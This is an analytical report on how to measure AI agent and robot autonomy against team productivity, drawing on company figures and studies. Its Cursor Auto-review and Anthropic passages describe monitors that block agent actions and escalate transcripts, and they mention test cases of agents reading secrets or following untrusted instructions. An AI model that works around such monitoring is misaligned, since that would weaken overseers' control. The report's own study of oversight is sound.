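Counting human actions avoids the problem of speed, but approvals and interruptions can change in opposite directions, as they do when Claude Code's users gain experience. Task complexity also has mixed effects. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But among other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 67% of actions on complex tasks and 87% on simple ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

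Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two figures are more useful together, because fewer interventions alone could mean that people had stopped caring about the result. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the average appears to cover all sessions, so the sessions with few interventions may not have been the ones that improved.

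Anthropic lists several other reasons for caution. The data come from one provider, and the strongest findings come from one product, which people use mostly for software. Part of the shift towards automatic approval may be people changing a default setting. Privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the data to check Claude's classifications. In the checks they could do, Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, but rarely made the opposite mistake. The study's estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop is therefore probably too high, although Anthropic cannot see any later review by its customers.

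Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in interactive Claude Code sessions. It covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude.

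Actions per prompt, a low-involvement metric, depended heavily on the user in this study. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Most of these ratings had little to do with job titles, since an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can be an expert without knowing the programming language. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model family. Comparing two agents by actions per prompt could therefore rank them wrongly if one had more expert users.

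The study also measured success, which it counted only when there was hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions with users of intermediate skill or better. So experts got both more work per prompt and better results. Part of the link between expertise and success could come from the method, because Claude rated both from the same transcript. Anthropic could not see whether anybody used the code afterwards. It also excluded non-interactive sessions, which make up a substantial share of activity and presumably involve people the least.

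Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* tries to supply the missing data on output by combining Claude Code records with productivity data from GitHub. It does this for whole sessions because productivity data fit a session better than a single turn. But the company still measures autonomy by turn duration and human involvement, regardless of the quality of the work.

### Automation scores from AI companies

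AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research is done by AI. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype from September 2026, uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

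Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal records. It found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. The levels describe roles and don't measure how long the human spent in them, which for supervising an AL4 task could be five minutes or most of an afternoon.

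The index also leaves out how Anthropic oversees its agents, so the 26% figure would be the same however many reviewers the company employed. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

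Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. METR examined speed directly in an eleven-week inquiry at Anthropic, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. If METR is right, most of the gain came from work in which people were still closely involved.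 Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not imply that the system works alone. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

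By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The company also reports how many researchers run four or more agents at the same time, a measure similar to the count of active robots that Olsen and Wood used to estimate fan-out. However, OpenAI uses each person's daily peak instead of an average, and it includes subagents started by other agents. A researcher who launches one agent that starts three helpers therefore reaches four without having to divide her attention between four jobs.

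### Untouched tasks and interrupted chats

The share of tasks completed without human intervention (the untouched share) is closer to neglect time than the automation scores are, provided someone checks whether the tasks succeeded. It is stricter than an ordinary success rate. If 60 of 100 long tasks succeed and people intervened in 32 of those 60, the success rate is 60% but the untouched share is 28%. Any intervention excludes a task from the untouched share, whether the person answered one question or spent an hour on repairs.

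In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention, in a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the main results. Between March and October, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write software for running finished models. Work that looked complete could still contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

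The tasks were not a fixed set, and OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports. If researchers learn which jobs an agent does well and stop giving it the others, the untouched share rises even if the agent stays the same.

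Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's time horizon greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's results would give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Some of this gap is expected, because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and Naam notes that specialists may be up to ten times faster. He also had to adjust for some ambiguous or impossible tasks that OpenAI's researchers give their agents. The exact multiples are therefore doubtful, but the difference between newcomers and specialists can't explain the whole gap.

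Companies that sell coding agents often report how rarely the agent interrupts the user. In the code editor Cursor, a feature called Auto-review uses a small AI model to check an agent's actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that most actions never reach this reviewer because other rules already allow them or confine them to a protected area. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it does see. It then sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user. The agent interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

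An "interruption" at Cursor is the agent stopping to involve the user, whereas in Anthropic's data it is the user stopping the agent. Interruption rates also depend on the unit counted. If an agent needed a person at a random 1% of its actions, with ten actions per prompt and four prompts per session, as in Anthropic's second study, it would need a person in about 10% of turns and 33% of sessions. Gomes and McPeak mention that some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but that figure is a share of actions and the 7% is a share of chats, so comparing them does not show how much Auto-review reduced interruptions.

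Cursor tested the reviewer's judgement on 6,122 examples that its staff labelled from their own developers' sessions, and on invented dangerous cases, such as attempts to read secrets or to follow instructions from an untrusted source. Gomes and McPeak do not report how often the reviewer allowed an action that it should have blocked. Without that error rate, readers cannot tell whether a fall in the share of interrupted chats means that the reviewer became more accurate or merely more permissive.

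## How is team productivity measured, and when does it rank agents differently?

A coding agent that seldom interrupts its user may be doing good work, or it may be making mistakes that somebody will find next week. Team productivity can tell the two apart, because the time people spend on mistakes counts against the agent. With human time as the resource, the formula is:

team productivity = accepted tasks / time spent on (setup + answers + monitoring + review + repair)

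Suppose a developer gives an agent ten bugs to fix. She spends 30 minutes giving instructions, 10 answering questions, and 20 on approvals and monitoring. After the agent finishes, she spends 50 minutes reviewing the fixes and 40 repairing them, and she rejects one. That is nine accepted fixes for two and a half hours of her time, or 3.6 per hour. If she had counted all ten fixes and only the time she spent before the agent finished, the result would have been ten per hour.

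### What goes into the ratio

Accepting work carelessly makes the ratio look better. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to draft a one-page brief with figures from company filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking the figures and finishes in six. The second analyst looks faster but leaves the wrong figures for someone to deal with later. Lijo therefore proposes that an independent auditor check finished work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which. The evaluation would then report the time saved together with any change in the share of work with defects.

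Lijo also tested how a reviewer's beliefs affect these two numbers, using an AI model to review AI-drafted briefs. When the reviewer believed the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment was small and had no human reviewers, but it shows how a team can gain speed just by checking less.

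The speedup from using an AI model can be much smaller once the time spent reviewing and repairing its work is counted. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average, and OpenAI's announcement said that AI models could do them roughly 100 times faster than experts. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also considered a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's output, asks for another attempt if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task herself if no attempt is good enough. On that basis, Lijo reports, GPT-5 would make experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Even if every output were perfect, reviewing the outputs would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. These figures were calculated for hypothetical workflows. The benchmark's prompts also contain the full context of each task, which an office worker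 would often have to find out and write down.

The method of averaging can also change whether an agent appears to save time. Suppose an agent turns a 10-minute task into a 15-minute one and a 100-minute task into a 70-minute one. Averaging the two ratios, 1.5 and 0.7, gives 1.1, a 10% slowdown, but total time falls from 110 minutes to 85, a 23% saving. Lijo recommends comparing totals, since managers usually want to know how many hours they have saved. Repair time is also easy to count twice. An earlier benchmark of Lijo's added the time spent redoing failed work to completion times that already included it, which is one reason the new paper replaces that benchmark.

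Agents use computing and calendar time as well as human time. The developer could have ten agents attempt each bug and let software pick the best fix, which might save her some time but would use about ten times as much computing. An evaluation should therefore report computing and calendar time beside the ratio. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for instance, measures the energy, running cost and completion time of each AI run. Lijo keeps minutes and money in separate columns because how much a minute is worth depends on who is using the agent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls for explicit accounting boundaries that include failed attempts and the human, robot and processor hours used in training. It warns that leaving out human effort overstates a robot's autonomy.

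### Human alone, agent alone, both together

A team's productivity means little without a baseline. Freedman and Williams (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, compare the team with the human alone. In their example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie but only six if a robot does jobs such as preheating the oven at the same time, so the robot saves a third of the steps. This saving is the robot's helpfulness, and it can be negative if the robot keeps dropping the flour. It can be measured in steps, time or effort, but Freedman and Williams warn against counting only the human's share, because a robot that could do the whole job would then score best by leaving the person nothing to do.

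Adding robots can make a team perform worse. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) uses a simulation to compare hospital deliveries with and without robots. Every robot fleet it tested resulted in more late deliveries than human staff alone. In one configuration, two robots added 0.37 percentage points to the share of late deliveries and 0.82 points to the share of late urgent ones. These increases are small, but hospitals presumably buy robots to reduce late deliveries. The robots needed help from staff and sometimes had to queue for it. Normalised support time rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to nearly 100 with four.

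When the agent is good, a team can easily outperform the human alone without outperforming the agent. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 tasks right, an agent gets 85, and the two together get 80. The team does better than the person, but the agent does better still by itself. Working together has helped only if the team outperforms whichever of the two does better alone.

The ratio also fails for the agent-alone baseline, because with no human time the denominator is zero, and any agent that completes a task unaided would count as infinitely productive, however slow it is. A comparison with the agent alone therefore has to use the quality or amount of work, or count the human time spent on the setup and final review that even an unattended agent needs.

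### An experiment with advertisements

The cleanest way to measure output per unit of human time is to give everybody the same amount of time. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recruited people online, randomly paired each with either another person or an AI agent, and gave every team 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only a human could submit an ad. The task was completed by 2,310 people, and the teams produced 11,138 ads. Excluding sessions in which a human partner had dropped out left 2,234 people and 11,024 ads.

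People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. The totals imply that human pairs still produced more per team, about 7.6 ads compared with about 5.8 for a person and an AI, but they used twice as much human time.

Separate raters scored the quality of the ads on a seven-point scale and gave those from human–AI teams 0.33 points more for text but 0.13 points less for images. The raters were equally likely to say they would click on ads from either kind of team. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which received about 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks per view, and ads with better images cost less per click. Overall, neither measure differed significantly between the two kinds of team.

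Whether the 50% gain holds for *accepted* output therefore depends on what the client wants. If an ad only has to perform as well as the others on X, the gain seems real. A client who cares about pictures might reject more of the human–AI ads. The human–AI ads were also more alike, and a near-copy counts as much as a new idea when output is measured by the number of submissions.

Ju and Aral's experiment compared people who had an AI partner with people who had a human one. It did not include people or agents working alone, so it cannot show whether either partner in a human–AI team improved on what the other would have done alone. Ju and Aral instead cite earlier research, including a review in which human–AI groups outperformed humans alone in 85% of studies.

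A low-involvement metric would have been hard to interpret here, because the result depends on what counts as involvement. People with an AI partner made 62% fewer direct edits to the text but sent 62% more messages, and everyone had the same 40 minutes. Among people with an AI partner, those who delegated more of the writing got better ratings for their text but submitted fewer ads. Ju and Aral suggest that the heaviest delegators may have been less engaged, in which case delegation itself did not lower their output.

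### Joint results against user effort

A single ratio cannot show what the next ten minutes of a person's time would buy. For that, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, plot the quality of the joint result against the effort that the user has put in. They call the approach collaborative effort scaling. A good agent's curve keeps rising as the user contributes more, and the user has reason to continue. They derive three measures from the curve:

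- *Overall utility* is the best result the team reaches at any point, averaged over tasks.
- *Refinement gain* is how much that best result improves on the first draft.
- *Usability drop* is how much worse the result would be if the user gave up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress.

Shen and colleagues tried this on travel planning. An agent drafted an itinerary for a traveller, played by GPT-4o, whose preferences it had to discover. They scored each draft by how well it satisfied common sense and the traveller's constraints. Sessions lasted at most 30 rounds, each a single exchange between user and agent, and they used the number of rounds as a proxy for effort. They tested four models, each in a version with one stage and a two-stage version that added a planning step to decide whether to involve the user.

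| Model | Agent alone | With user, one-stage | With user, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.441 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.496 | 0.498 |

The scores are for the final plan. These models are old, so the table is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current agents. The results don't support Shen and colleagues' claim that collaboration "consistently outperforms fully autonomous baselines". GPT-4o did worse with a user in both versions, apparently because it tended to get stuck in loops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse with a user in one version and better in the other, although the model and the simulated user were the same, so its result depended heavily on how the developers had arranged the collaboration.

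Most of the improvement came early, and all the curves flattened after about five rounds. With one-stage Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the first draft scored 0.643, and the best later version scored only 0.037 higher. Dividing the score by the number of rounds would therefore favor stopping at the first draft, even if it exceeded the user's budget. The ratio makes sense only if it counts acceptable plans and gives no credit for the others.

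The curve also shows differences that are missing from the final scores. The two versions of Claude 4.0 Sonnet finished almost level, but an impatient user would have lost 21% of the final score with the one-stage version and 35% with the two-stage version. Overall utility somewhat overstates performance. Two-stage GPT-4o averaged 0.544 at its best moments but finished at 0.492, so the traveller would have had to recognise the best plan and stop there to get the higher score.

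Rounds are a crude measure of effort, because a one-word reply counts the same as a page of corrections. Shen and colleagues also counted the text the simulated user wrote, and found that GPT-4o and Llama often needed substantially more of it without a matching improvement. Neither count includes reading and checking. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a mathematics professor who got one useful idea from AI models but spent so long verifying flawed proofs that working without the models would have been faster.

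### Return on human effort in robot fleets

Robotics researchers have a ratio of their own for robots that learn from the people who help them. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, call it return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of human supervisors and N the number of robots. In the experiments, the reward is one point for each success, and human time is the time supervisors spend steering robots or resetting ones that have failed. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

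Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors on three tasks, such as walking and turning a cube in a robotic hand, and compared rules for deciding which robot gets help. Their own rule sends supervisors first to robots that have failed, then to those whose next action is uncertain, then to those likely to fail. At the start, though, it leaves failed robots idle so that the supervisors can teach the others. A count of active robots would fall during this period, but the teaching improves the control program that the whole fleet shares. The rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, but its advantage was small in a physical test in which two people supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks.

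Hoque and colleagues varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. The two kinds of walking robot succeeded more often with more supervisors, but return on human effort was highest with ten. A company with spare staff and a deadline might still prefer 25. Return on human effort can also be misleading when people spend very little time helping. Early in the cube task, a rule that considered only the robots' uncertainty had an excellent return despite producing few successes, because it had led to almost no requests for help.

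Because of the factor M / N, this measure differs slightly from output per human hour. If twice as many supervisors gave the same total help, the score would double, even though the fleet used the same amount of human time. The measure is therefore safest for comparing rules with the same number of supervisors. The simulation also used trained programs as supervisors and assumed that they could switch between robots instantly. Real operators need time to work out what has happened to a robot, so the same fleet would probably require more effort from them. A later paper, *IIFL* (2023), applies the measure to fleets whose supervisors don't all act alike.

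### How the ranking reverses

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents. Agent A needs 2 minutes of setup and then works alone for 60 minutes, but 30% of its tasks fail. Agent B also works for 60 minutes per task and needs three 2-minute contacts, 20 minutes apart, but only 5% of its tasks fail. A person needs 40 minutes to repair a failed task from either agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
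| Fan-out (NT / IT + 1) | 60 / 2 + 1 = 31 | 20 / 2 + 1 = 11 |
| Contact time per task | 2 min | 6 min |
| Average repair time per task | 30% × 40 = 12 min | 5% × 40 = 2 min |
| Human time per accepted task | 14 min | 8 min |
| Accepted tasks per human hour | 4.3 | 7.5 |

A's fan-out is almost three times B's, but an hour of human time yields 4.3 accepted tasks with A and 7.5 with B. If a person starts 31 tasks with A, matching its fan-out, nine of them will have failed after about an hour, and she will have six hours of repairs to do. If she runs 11 copies of B instead, she can expect about 22 minutes of repairs.

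B has the higher fan-out if the company counts repair as interaction time. A then has a neglect time of 60 minutes and an interaction time of 14, which gives a fan-out of 5.3. B's three stretches of work also add up to 60 minutes, but they take only 8 minutes of human time, which gives 8.5. In practice, people often measure interaction time only while the agent is running, so their fan-out figures leave out later repairs.

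Some evaluations report human involvement and output without combining them. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026), written for field tests of robots meant for the Moon, lists an "autonomy ratio", which is 1 − RAD, beside output measures such as area mapped per metre travelled. A would rank above B on this ratio, with 97% against 91%. A reader who also saw the failure rates would know that this ranking was flawed, but would need the repair time to know how much the flaw mattered.

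Which agent is better depends on how long a repair takes. A saves 4 minutes of contact per task compared with B but produces 25 more failures per hundred tasks, so it is better only if a repair takes less than 4 / 0.25 = 16 minutes. Lijo calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost. An evaluator can publish this one number without guessing how long each customer's repairs take. A team that can fix a bad slide in five minutes should choose A, but B is the better choice if failures corrupt a customer database.

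The example assumes that noticing failures takes people no time. If somebody has to spend ten minutes reviewing every task, the rates fall to 2.5 an hour for A and 3.3 for B. B still ranks above A, and the 16-minute threshold stays the same, because the review adds the same amount of time to both. If B's user has already checked part of the work during her contacts with the agent, her final review may be shorter, which would increase B's lead.

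### Slow robots and uncounted engineers

Driving more slowly lengthens a robot's neglect time but may not make the team more productive. Suppose a robot travels at one metre per second, meets an obstacle every 60 metres and then stands still for 20 seconds while the operator attends to it. Its fan-out is four, and four robots together cover 240 metres in each 80-second cycle, or three metres per second. At half the speed, fan-out rises to seven, but seven robots cover 420 metres in 140 seconds, which is still three metres per second. The operator needs three more robots to cover the same ground. A single robot covers 43% less ground at half speed than at full speed in the same time.

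However, speed is the wrong measure for some jobs. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot whose task was to study the rocks and trees along the way might do better by slowing down. So whether longer neglect is an improvement depends on which output the evaluator measures.

Fan-out is lower for a robot that takes its orders in formal logic, because the time spent writing them counts as interaction. Writing a long specification for a coding agent also takes the user's time, but a log that starts when the agent starts won't include it.

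Even fan-out usually omits the time engineers spend building the robot. Olsen and Goodrich count the repeated rounds of engineering and programming needed to build an autonomous robot as a form of interaction. A robot that runs unattended for an hour may have taken its designers months to build. If engineers spend 200 hours on a change that saves users 6 minutes per task, the team needs 2,000 tasks to get the time back. The change is therefore worth making for a company with 10,000 similar tasks, but not for a laboratory that plans 50 runs. *Physical AI* recommends spreading such one-time effort over all the robots and tasks that benefit.

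### When the two measures agree

Low-involvement metrics and team productivity tend to agree when failures are easy to see and take little time to handle. Suppose the two agents generate logo designs, and the user can reject a bad one at a glance and start another attempt instead of repairing it. A then needs 2 minutes of human time per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, which yields 21 accepted designs per human hour. B yields 9.5, so A now wins on both measures. This assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is often untrue of harder work. METR found many tasks on which an agent fails every time.

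Hidden failures are hard to rule out. By a standard statistical rule, which Lijo applies to AI drafts, a team must check about 300 drafts and find no defects to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are defective. This checking also counts as human time, and the team has to do it before it can safely stop reviewing.

The person must also use the time the agent frees. If she starts one task with A and waits for it, each accepted task takes her 74 minutes, with 62 for setup and waiting and an average of 12 for repair. With B it takes 68 minutes. If she could do the task by hand in 40 minutes, both agents make her slower. *Joules-to-GDP* counts waiting for AI output as part of the expert's time, which is right for someone who just waits but too strict for someone who does other work meanwhile. In the hospital simulation, robots even broke up useful gaps. With two robots, staff had 11.5 fewer minutes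 a day per 100 beds in idle stretches of at least ten minutes.

Finally, the tasks must be independent. If three colleagues are waiting for the result of a task, a failure that takes 40 minutes to repair can waste another two hours of their time. A would then lose to B by a much wider margin, although neither agent's fan-out would change. Some users also want more contact with the agent than it needs. Talamadupula, Srivastava and Kephart (2017) argue in *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* that high neglect tolerance is not good in itself, and that medical professionals may prefer a less independent agent. When several specialists are planning one operation, each decision can change what the others need to do, so an agent that works alone for an hour may spend most of it on a plan they have already abandoned.

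## When does less human involvement lower the performance of robot teams?

When a robot fails, its team loses time repairing it. A robot that does its own part perfectly can also slow the team down if its human partner doesn't know what it is doing and gets in its way. Other losses appear only when the person has to take over or has more robots than she can look after. Researchers have studied each of these problems in experiments and have also found cases in which people did better by leaving robots alone.

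### An agent that makes no mistakes

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested whether more autonomy can hurt a team even when the agent is completely reliable. The study used Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which a person and a software agent fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each partner controls one figure on the screen. The partners can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room. The agent remembers every room it has visited and never makes an error.

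The researchers compared four levels of autonomy, which they ranked partly by neglect tolerance.

| Level | What the person told the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every step, such as go to a room, enter it, pick up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as go to and enter a room | Nothing, though it did more per command |
| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver | Which room to search |
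| 4 | To achieve the goal | Everything, including whether to look for a block or deliver one |

At level 4 the agent could finish the whole job alone, so its neglect time was unlimited and, by the fan-out formula, one person could run any number of such agents. At every level, however, the agent reported only that it had completed a command. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out all other communication to see what happens when designers add autonomy without helping the partners coordinate.

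Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played once at each level. As autonomy rose, they gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding to work with. They also became less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next, a problem that Johnson and colleagues call opacity. Average completion time fell as autonomy increased up to a point, and then rose.

That downturn is weak evidence by itself, because the differences in time could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of the students were fastest at one of the three levels other than level 4, but that is only about two students more than the 75% expected if the level made no difference. Completion times varied by roughly 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical slip added perhaps 30 seconds, so an experiment of this size was unlikely to detect the effect in completion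 times even if it was real.

The errors are more informative. The team needed only one block of each colour, so time was wasted when both partners held blocks of the same colour. Almost all of this waste occurred at level 4, where the agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often. The students lost ten blocks by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order, five of them at level 4 and three at level 1. Johnson and colleagues attribute the losses at level 1 to the work of steering two figures at once and those at level 4 to opacity, though ten blocks are too few to confirm this.

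Students had used commands to direct the agent, but giving them also told the students what the agent would be doing. A student who told the agent to find the red block, for example, knew that it would not be looking for the blue one. At level 4 she no longer had to give the command, so she lost this information. This may be why 63% of the students thought their team had performed best at level 3 and only 17% chose level 4. One student described level 3 as "automatic, but still have control".

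None of this would show up in a metric that rewards low human involvement. The agent spent much less time idle at level 4 than at level 1, which would count as progress if measured by the number of active robots, as in Olsen and Wood's work. But the teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks at every level, and they did not finish correspondingly sooner when the agent was busier.

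### What partners need to tell each other

The experiment tested a silent agent, so it can't show that autonomy itself caused the errors. A level-4 agent that announced "I have the blue block" might have done best. People say such things when they can. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a second Blocks World experiment, in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of what they said typically concerned where blocks were and how each person was getting on, although a team could finish the task without this information. The share rose when the researchers made the order of the blocks more complicated, and progress updates then became the most common kind of message.

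From this work Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design, a method in which designers first work out how partners depend on each other and then decide what the agent should do alone. In this method, an agent should be *observable*, so its partner can tell what it is doing and what it knows, *predictable* enough for the partner to plan around it, and *directable*, so the partner can change what it does. In Blocks World, the agent could announce the colour it was carrying, search the rooms in a known order and accept a request to leave the green block to the person. These additions would use some human attention, so the agent might score slightly worse on a low-involvement metric even if the team finished sooner.

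Johnson and Bradshaw's institute, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, used coactive design to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and came first. Teams had to control a simulated humanoid robot over a restricted data link while it drove a vehicle, walked over rough ground and attached a hose. Operators had good reason to want a robot they could understand and redirect. However, the teams also differed in software, staff and practice, so the result doesn't show how much coactive design contributed.

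### Taking over after a long absence

Blocks World players never had to rescue the agent, but in most real systems somebody does. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them. Typically, the machine does the routine work and the operator handles abnormal conditions, which are often the hardest to deal with. The operator has less practice than before, because the machine has been doing the work, and has had little reason to watch closely while everything went well.

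Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose a rescue robot has searched a collapsed building by itself for forty minutes and then gets stuck. Its operator has to find out where it is, which passages it has tried and whether its map is still right. Then she has to steer it out with a joystick she may not have touched for weeks.

A longer neglect time can lengthen the interaction time that follows it, because the operator may lose track of the robot. If a robot runs alone for 600 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, its fan-out is 31. If it needs 100 seconds of attention, its fan-out is only 7. Designers will overestimate how many robots a person can manage if they measure interaction time after short absences and still use that figure once the robot can run alone for much longer.

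A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. It divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The degree of automation was higher if the machine did more within a stage or took over later stages. The meta-analysis looked separately at performance when the automation worked and when it had failed and a person had to do the task by hand.

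| Measure | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Operator's reported workload | −0.24 |
| Operator's awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

These are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine results and somewhat less work, but also with lower awareness and worse recovery. The harm seemed most likely when the machine went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. For a rescue team, this would mean going from software that marks likely survivors on a map to software that recommends where to send the robot next. One plausible explanation is that people must study the map to choose a destination themselves, but can accept a recommendation without looking at it.

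The averages hide differences between the experiments. In some there was no trade-off between routine work and recovery, and in others people recovered best with a medium degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such systems is emergent. The table is therefore more useful for identifying risks to test than for predicting how a particular control room will perform.

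Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation saves an operator two minutes per task, but each failure now takes her 40 minutes to sort out instead of ten. She saves time overall if fewer than one task in 15 fails. If nothing fails during an evaluation, the evaluators will measure the two minutes saved per task but not the extra 30 minutes each failure would take. If a slow recovery could injure someone, the trade-off shouldn't be measured in minutes.

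### Operators with time to spare

People also recover slowly because they are busy with other robots. Whetten and colleagues questioned the aim of giving each operator as many robots as she can handle, and tested whether two people sharing a fleet do better than one person alone. Sixteen participants worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, mostly married couples. They searched simulated buildings for explosives. Half of the solo operators and pairs had six bomb-sniffing robots, and the other half had eight mine-sweepers as well. A "commander" asked them questions in a chat window every 12 or 13 seconds so that the researchers could estimate their spare attention.

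When managing both kinds of robot, people working in pairs answered 42% more of the commander's questions than solo operators did and reported 27% less time pressure. Each person in a pair also kept over 35% fewer robots active. Whetten and colleagues conclude that fan-out can fall without performance falling.

Pairs of operators found more in total than solo operators, but less per person. In 20 minutes, solo operators found an average of 28 mines and pairs found 30.5 between them. With bomb-sniffers only, solo operators found five bombs and pairs found about seven, although the difference per person could have been due to chance. Because the pairs used twice as much human time, their team productivity was lower, and for mines it was little more than half that of the solo operators.

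Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task. Six robots were enough to search five buildings, so a second operator couldn't speed up the search much. Most of the mines lay around the entrances, and once those mines were gone, the rest were harder to find and less important. A pair of operators therefore had spare attention but little useful work to do.

A simulation tested how an operator's spare attention affects a robot team's work. Each robot's performance rises while the operator attends to it and falls while she doesn't. An operator at full capacity leaves each robot as soon as it is performing well enough and returns just as it drops to the lowest acceptable level. With fewer robots, she can return earlier or stay longer, which keeps each one performing better. In the simulation, each robot needed a tenth of the operator's time, so she could run ten. But the team did the most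 work when she ran only five, using half her capacity.

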